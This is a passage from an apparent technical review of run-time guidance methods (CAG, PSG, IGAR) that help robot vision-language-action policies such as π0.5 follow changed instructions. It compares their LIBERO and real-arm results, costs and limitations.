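| π0.5, corrected test | 53 / 11 / 21 / 17 | 47 / 18 / 34 / 9 |
| GR00T N1.7, corrected test | 51 / 9 / 10 / 10 | 1 / 0 / 2 / 0 |
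| LangForce | 48 / 10 / 11 / 15 | 11 / 10 / 4 / 2 |
| APT | 62 / 17 / 20 / 12 | 62 / 24 / 10 / 12 |
| CounterAlign | 63 / 26 / 46 / 29 | 60 / 51 / 41 / 11 |

With the correction, π0.5 averages 26% on changed requests and APT 28%, so most of APT's apparent lead disappears. BayesVLA, which Xu and colleagues tested only on the Object suite, scored 10% there, about the same as the corrected π0.5.

LangForce does no better on changed requests than GR00T N1.7, which has a similar design and no special training for language. LangForce scores low with swapped objects, and Xu and colleagues suggest that it relies too much on the instruction and too little on the image. That would be an instruction shortcut, which LangForce's ratio wouldn't discourage because it compares policies with and without the whole instruction. Zhang and colleagues point out that such a comparison doesn't separate using the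 instruction to locate an object from using it to recall a memorised place. But GR00T N1.7 does even worse with swapped objects, so the weakness may come from the base design. Testing LangForce's own base policy on LIBERO-PRO would show whether it does.

CounterAlign has better evidence than any other method in the table. Kondoh and colleagues measured π0.5 at 25% on changed requests and 27% with swapped objects, both close to the corrected figures. CounterAlign reached 41% on both.

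## Correcting a trained policy while it runs

Guidance changes a policy's output at run time without changing its weights. It computes a new movement, unlike rewriting rules and verifiers. The technique comes from image generation, where it makes a picture match its text description more closely.

### Amplifying the effect of the instruction

Fang and colleagues call their version Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG). From the same images, it predicts one action chunk with the instruction and another without it. The difference between them is the instruction's contribution, which CAG multiplies by a guidance scale ω:

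$$a = a_{\text{uncond}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{cond}} - a_{\text{uncond}})$$

A scale of 1 gives the ordinary policy. Suppose the scene's usual object is on the left and the requested one is on the right. Without the instruction, the arm would move 4 cm to the left (−4), and with it only 2 cm to the left (−2). Scales of 1.5 and 3 then give

$$-4 + 1.5 \times 2 = -1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -4 + 3 \times 2 = +2$$

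At a scale of 1.5 the arm still moves left, though less, and at 3 it moves right. However, a large scale can make the arm overshoot. If the ordinary policy would already move it 4 cm to the right, even a scale of 1.5 increases that to 8 cm.

*ACG* (2025) gives the version of guidance that works with probabilities:

$$\pi_\lambda(a \mid o, \ell) \propto \pi(a \mid o, \ell) \left(\frac{\pi(a \mid o, \ell)}{\pi(a \mid o)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

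Here λ corresponds to ω − 1, and the fraction is the ratio that training with LangForce is meant to increase. If a policy gives the usual task a probability of 95% from the image alone, and 60% when the instruction asks for another task, a λ of 0.5 raises the probability of the requested task from 40% to 70%. CAG extrapolates from finished movements instead of computing these probabilities. Fang and colleagues describe this as a heuristic, and it can produce a movement towards neither object.

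### Results on counterfactual instructions

CAG has two variants. The training-free one gets its second prediction by giving the same policy a blank instruction. The other trains a separate vision-only policy on the same demonstrations, which avoids the unfamiliar blank input. The table gives average simulation results (%) on LIBERO-CF for no guidance, training-free CAG, and CAG with a vision-only policy, in that order.

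| Policy | Touches requested object | Completes requested task | Completes old task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 30.8 → 40.5 → 46.3 | 13.2 → 16.8 → 21.7 | 60.9 → 43.5 → 36.2 |
| π0 | 28.8 → 31.9 → 37.3 | 9.6 → 9.6 → 10.4 | 45.0 → 27.6 → 25.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 → 5.8 → 11.3 | 0.4 → 0.9 → 2.1 | 78.6 → 76.3 → 41.0 |
| X-VLA | 37.3 → 39.7 → 41.0 | 13.8 → 19.5 → 17.1 | 39.3 → 42.6 → 31.1 |

Even with the better variant, π0.5 fails almost four in five requests and completes the old task more often than the new one.

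Guidance is also better at preventing the old task than at producing the requested one, and in some of the prevented cases the policy still attempts the old task but fails to complete it. With training-free CAG, π0 touched the old object nearly as often as before (59.3% against 63.0%) but completed the old task much less often, while its success on the requested task stayed at 9.6%.

Image generators usually learn both predictions in one network, by training with the text description removed at random. When Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 this way, its success on CF-Spatial fell from 24.4% to 3.7%, even with guidance. They conclude that the missing instructions weakened the policy's use of language, which is plausible because the policy can infer the task from most LIBERO scenes without the instruction. *Habilis-β* (2026) nevertheless trains its policy with instructions randomly replaced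 by a learned token.

On a real Franka arm, Fang and colleagues tested the variant with a vision-only policy on 18 instructions in six scenes. π0.5 completed the task in 94 of 180 trials without guidance and 125 with it. On the 12 instructions with at most one demonstration each, success rose from 46 to 73 of 120 trials. Success rose most, from 4 to 13 of 20 trials, when the arm had to put a cup on a plate or in a basket instead of stacking it. The arm hardly improved at choosing the left or right cup instead of the middle one, reaching the correct cup in 7 of 20 trials, up from 5.

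Fang and colleagues' counts don't support their further claim that guidance improved success on every multi-step instruction. With guidance, π0.5 succeeded at stopping after the apple in 7 of 10 trials, up from 2. Its success at pouring Sprite or Fanta stayed the same, and its success at moving the banana before the apple fell from 5 to 4.

A few extra demonstrations can help as much as guidance. The table gives successes in 40 real trials, ten for each of four alternative instructions.

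| Demonstrations per alternative | π0.5 | π0.5 with CAG |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 8 |
| 1 | 8 | 20 |
| 2 | 22 | 30 |

Guidance helped on only one of the four instructions when there were no demonstrations of the alternatives. Two demonstrations without guidance worked about as well as one demonstration with guidance.

The effect on ordinary tasks is less clear. On the six dominant tasks in the real scenes, the policy succeeded in 52 of 60 trials with guidance and 48 without. But when Zhang and colleagues ran training-free CAG on the original LIBERO tasks, π0.5's average success rate fell from 96.7% to 87.7%, and one long task dropped from 70% to 8%. The real-robot test used a separate vision-only policy rather than a blank instruction, so the drop in simulation may have occurred because blank instructions were unfamiliar to the policy.

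*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zhan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines the same contrast with training on paraphrases. Without the paraphrase training, steering barely changed π0.5's average on reworded LIBERO-Goal instructions (75.6% to 76.4%) or on new combinations of familiar objects (49.7% to 48.0%). The largest gain with steering was on blank instructions, where π0's success rose from 25.2% to 63.4%. Steering can't explain this gain, because with a blank instruction the two predictions should be identical, leaving no difference to amplify. The steered version had probably also trained with missing instructions.

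### When the instruction recalls the wrong place

Amplifying the instruction helps only if the instruction's overall effect is to move the arm towards the requested object. In the masking experiment on π0.5, the image route led the arm to a moved object and the direct route led it to the old location. CAG amplifies both effects. When Zhang and colleagues moved the alphabet soup, CAG cut π0.5's correct reaches from 21 to 5 of 50 trials, and in most of the other trials the arm ended at the butter, which was now in the soup's old place. With the orange juice, where the useful effect was apparently stronger, CAG raised correct reaches from 14 to 47.

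Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG), the method Zhang and colleagues propose, measures the two effects separately. At each round of flow matching, it computes the policy's direction *v*, then recomputes it with each route masked:

$$v_g = v - v_{\text{image route masked}}, \qquad v_d = v - v_{\text{direct route masked}}$$

It then uses the direction

$$\tilde{v} = v + a\,v_g - b\,v_d$$

with *a* = 5 and *b* = 1. Setting *b* to 1 removes the direct route's effect completely. For the image route, PSG masks only the connections from the main camera's image tokens to the nouns and their modifiers, and it leaves the opening and closing of the gripper unchanged.

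Suppose the object has moved from left to right and the policy's direction is −2, still to the left. If the image route contributes +1 and the direct route −2, PSG gives

$$-2 + 5 \times 1 - 1 \times (-2) = +5$$

If the two effects add up, the whole instruction contributes −1. CAG with a scale of 1.5 adds half of that again, giving −2.5 and sending the arm further in the wrong direction.

The table compares the two methods on π0.5 in simulation. Except in the first row, each cell gives the percentage of trials in which the requested object was the first one the gripper closed on (or touched, in tasks without grasping), followed by the success rate.

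| Test | π0.5 | With training-free CAG | With PSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LIBERO, success only | 96.7 | 87.7 | 95.2 |
| Objects swapped, Object suite | 22.0 / 16.6 | 26.6 / 16.4 | 52.6 / 40.8 |
| Objects swapped, three suites | 62.6 / 31.7 | 61.1 / 29.6 | 76.5 / 44.7 |
| Different task requested, three suites | 44.6 / 29.6 | 47.7 / 32.1 | 50.4 / 34.3 |
| LIBERO-CF, three suites | 17.7 / 12.3 | 24.7 / 17.9 | 30.9 / 18.2 |

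PSG's advantage is large when objects have moved and small when only the request changes. On LIBERO-CF its success rate is about the same as CAG's.

The headline gain on the Object suite needs qualification. In the five tasks where the requested object didn't land at another task's training location, correct reaches still rose from 14.0% to 46.4%, and success from 8.8% to 25.2%. Zhang and colleagues also chose *a* and *b* on development tasks that overlap with the test. On trials that shared neither a task nor a starting state with the development trials, the gain was smaller, but success still doubled from 13.9% to 28.2%.

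The average combines very different results for individual objects. With PSG, the arm reached the moved milk in 46 of 50 trials, up from none, but it never reached the salad dressing, BBQ sauce or ketchup.

A policy trained with Zhan and colleagues' method did slightly better than PSG on swapped objects, with 78.7% correct reaches and 46.1% success. Like CAG, it amplifies the whole instruction, but CAG brought no such gain on the standard π0.5, so most of the improvement probably comes from how the policy was trained.

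### Redistributing attention

Instruction-Guided Attention Recalibration (IGAR), which Zhang, Zhu and colleagues introduced with ICBench, changes attention inside the network instead of comparing two predictions. Its targets are attention sinks, tokens that draw a lot of attention whatever they contain. In π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, it works in three steps:

1. It finds sinks by looking for tokens with extreme values in a few dimensions of the network's internal state.
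2. It selects attention heads (the parallel units that compute attention in each layer) that attend to the image without concentrating on image sinks.
3. In those heads, it cuts attention to text sinks by 40% and shares the freed attention among the other text tokens.

The third step only moves attention from one text token to another, so it leaves the image's share of a head's attention unchanged, even though Zhang, Zhu and colleagues present the method as a correction for the dominance of vision. If a head gives 70% of its attention to the image, 20% to a text sink and 10% to the other words, the new shares are 70%, 12% and 18%.

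ICBench instructions contradict the scene, so lower completion rates on the original task are better. The table gives completion rates (%) in simulation, without and with IGAR, averaged over the four types of contradiction. The last column uses normal instructions, so higher is better there.

| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | Normal instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 92.2 → 79.3 | 93.5 → 89.7 | 84.8 → 42.3 | 97.1 → 96.7 |
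| π0.5 | 97.0 → 96.0 | 92.8 → 90.2 | 93.0 → 90.4 | 97.8 → 96.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.7 → 87.8 | 98.4 → 85.8 | 96.2 → 64.8 | 98.0 → 98.5 |

IGAR barely affects π0.5. Its largest effect is on π0, but Zhang, Zhu and colleagues used a different procedure for that model, based on contrasting predictions, so the result isn't evidence that redistributing attention works.

The policies still succeed with normal instructions under IGAR, so it clearly does more than damage them. But it may only make them more fragile when the text is unfamiliar. That fragility would also lower completion most on Goal, where the policy needs the text to choose a task. Harmless paraphrases would be a useful control, because a policy that had detected the contradiction should still follow "put the dark bowl on the plate" when the bowl is black. On a real Franka arm with a contradictory instruction, IGAR made π0 hover or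 close its gripper on nothing, which could equally mean that π0 detected the contradiction or that the unfamiliar text disrupted its control.

In some of their tests, Zhan and colleagues blank or mask the instruction and count completing the original task as a success, the opposite of how ICBench scores it. A policy that ignored language could do very well on those tests and would get the worst possible score on ICBench. Neither score shows whether guidance helps a robot carry out a different, feasible request, which is what LIBERO-CF measures.

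### What each correction needs

| Method | Extra computation | Second model | Strength settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAG, training-free | A second full prediction | No | ω = 1.5, or 3 for OpenVLA-OFT |
| CAG with a vision-only policy | A second full prediction | Yes | The same |
| PSG | A second pass through the backbone and two more through the action expert per round | No | *a* = 5, *b* = 1 |
| IGAR on π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT | Changes to attention within the ordinary prediction | No | Several thresholds and a 40% cut |

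These corrections add a modest delay. Fang and colleagues measured 80 milliseconds per action chunk for π0.5, 127 for training-free CAG and 133 for CAG with the second policy. The second policy also nearly doubled the memory needed. On a different GPU, Zhang and colleagues measured about 160 milliseconds for π0.5, 237 for CAG and 250 for PSG. Training the vision-only policy for LIBERO took about three hours on eight high-end GPUs.

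CAG is sensitive to its guidance scale, because a scale large enough to overcome a strong scene shortcut also exaggerates the movement. *SENTINEL* (2025) found the same trade-off in whole-body humanoid control. Raising the scale from 1 to 5 made the motion match the command better but lowered the success rate. *Habilis-β* limits the exaggeration by rescaling the guided prediction to the size of the ordinary one while keeping its direction.

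PSG is much less sensitive to *a*. With *b* fixed at 1, setting *a* to 1, 2, 5 or 8 gave between 98 and 107 correct reaches in 200 trials with swapped objects, compared with 42 without guidance. IGAR's effect on OpenVLA-OFT weakened when Zhang, Zhu and colleagues cut attention to text sinks by much more or much less than 40%, or changed too many layers. They chose IGAR's settings using LIBERO-Goal, where it also does best.

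CAG and PSG can only strengthen the language grounding a policy has retained. PSG fails on the BBQ sauce because π0.5 doesn't link that name to the right bottle. With π0, which has lost the link between names and objects more generally, PSG produced 6 correct reaches and no successes in 500 trials.

Finding the object is not always enough for the policy to complete the task. When Zhang and colleagues moved objects more than 30 cm in LIBERO-Goal, PSG raised correct reaches from 24% to 50%, but success only from 6% to 13%. When they replaced the policy's own signal with a push towards the object's true position, correct reaches rose to 81% but success only to 18%. Most of the remaining failures at that distance therefore happen after the arm has found its target.

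Guidance could also supply training data, which might remove the need for guidance at run time. *DeRail* (2026) steers π0.5 when the instruction changes mid-task, then trains the policy on its own successful runs. It reports that successful runs with steering make better training data than successful runs without it.
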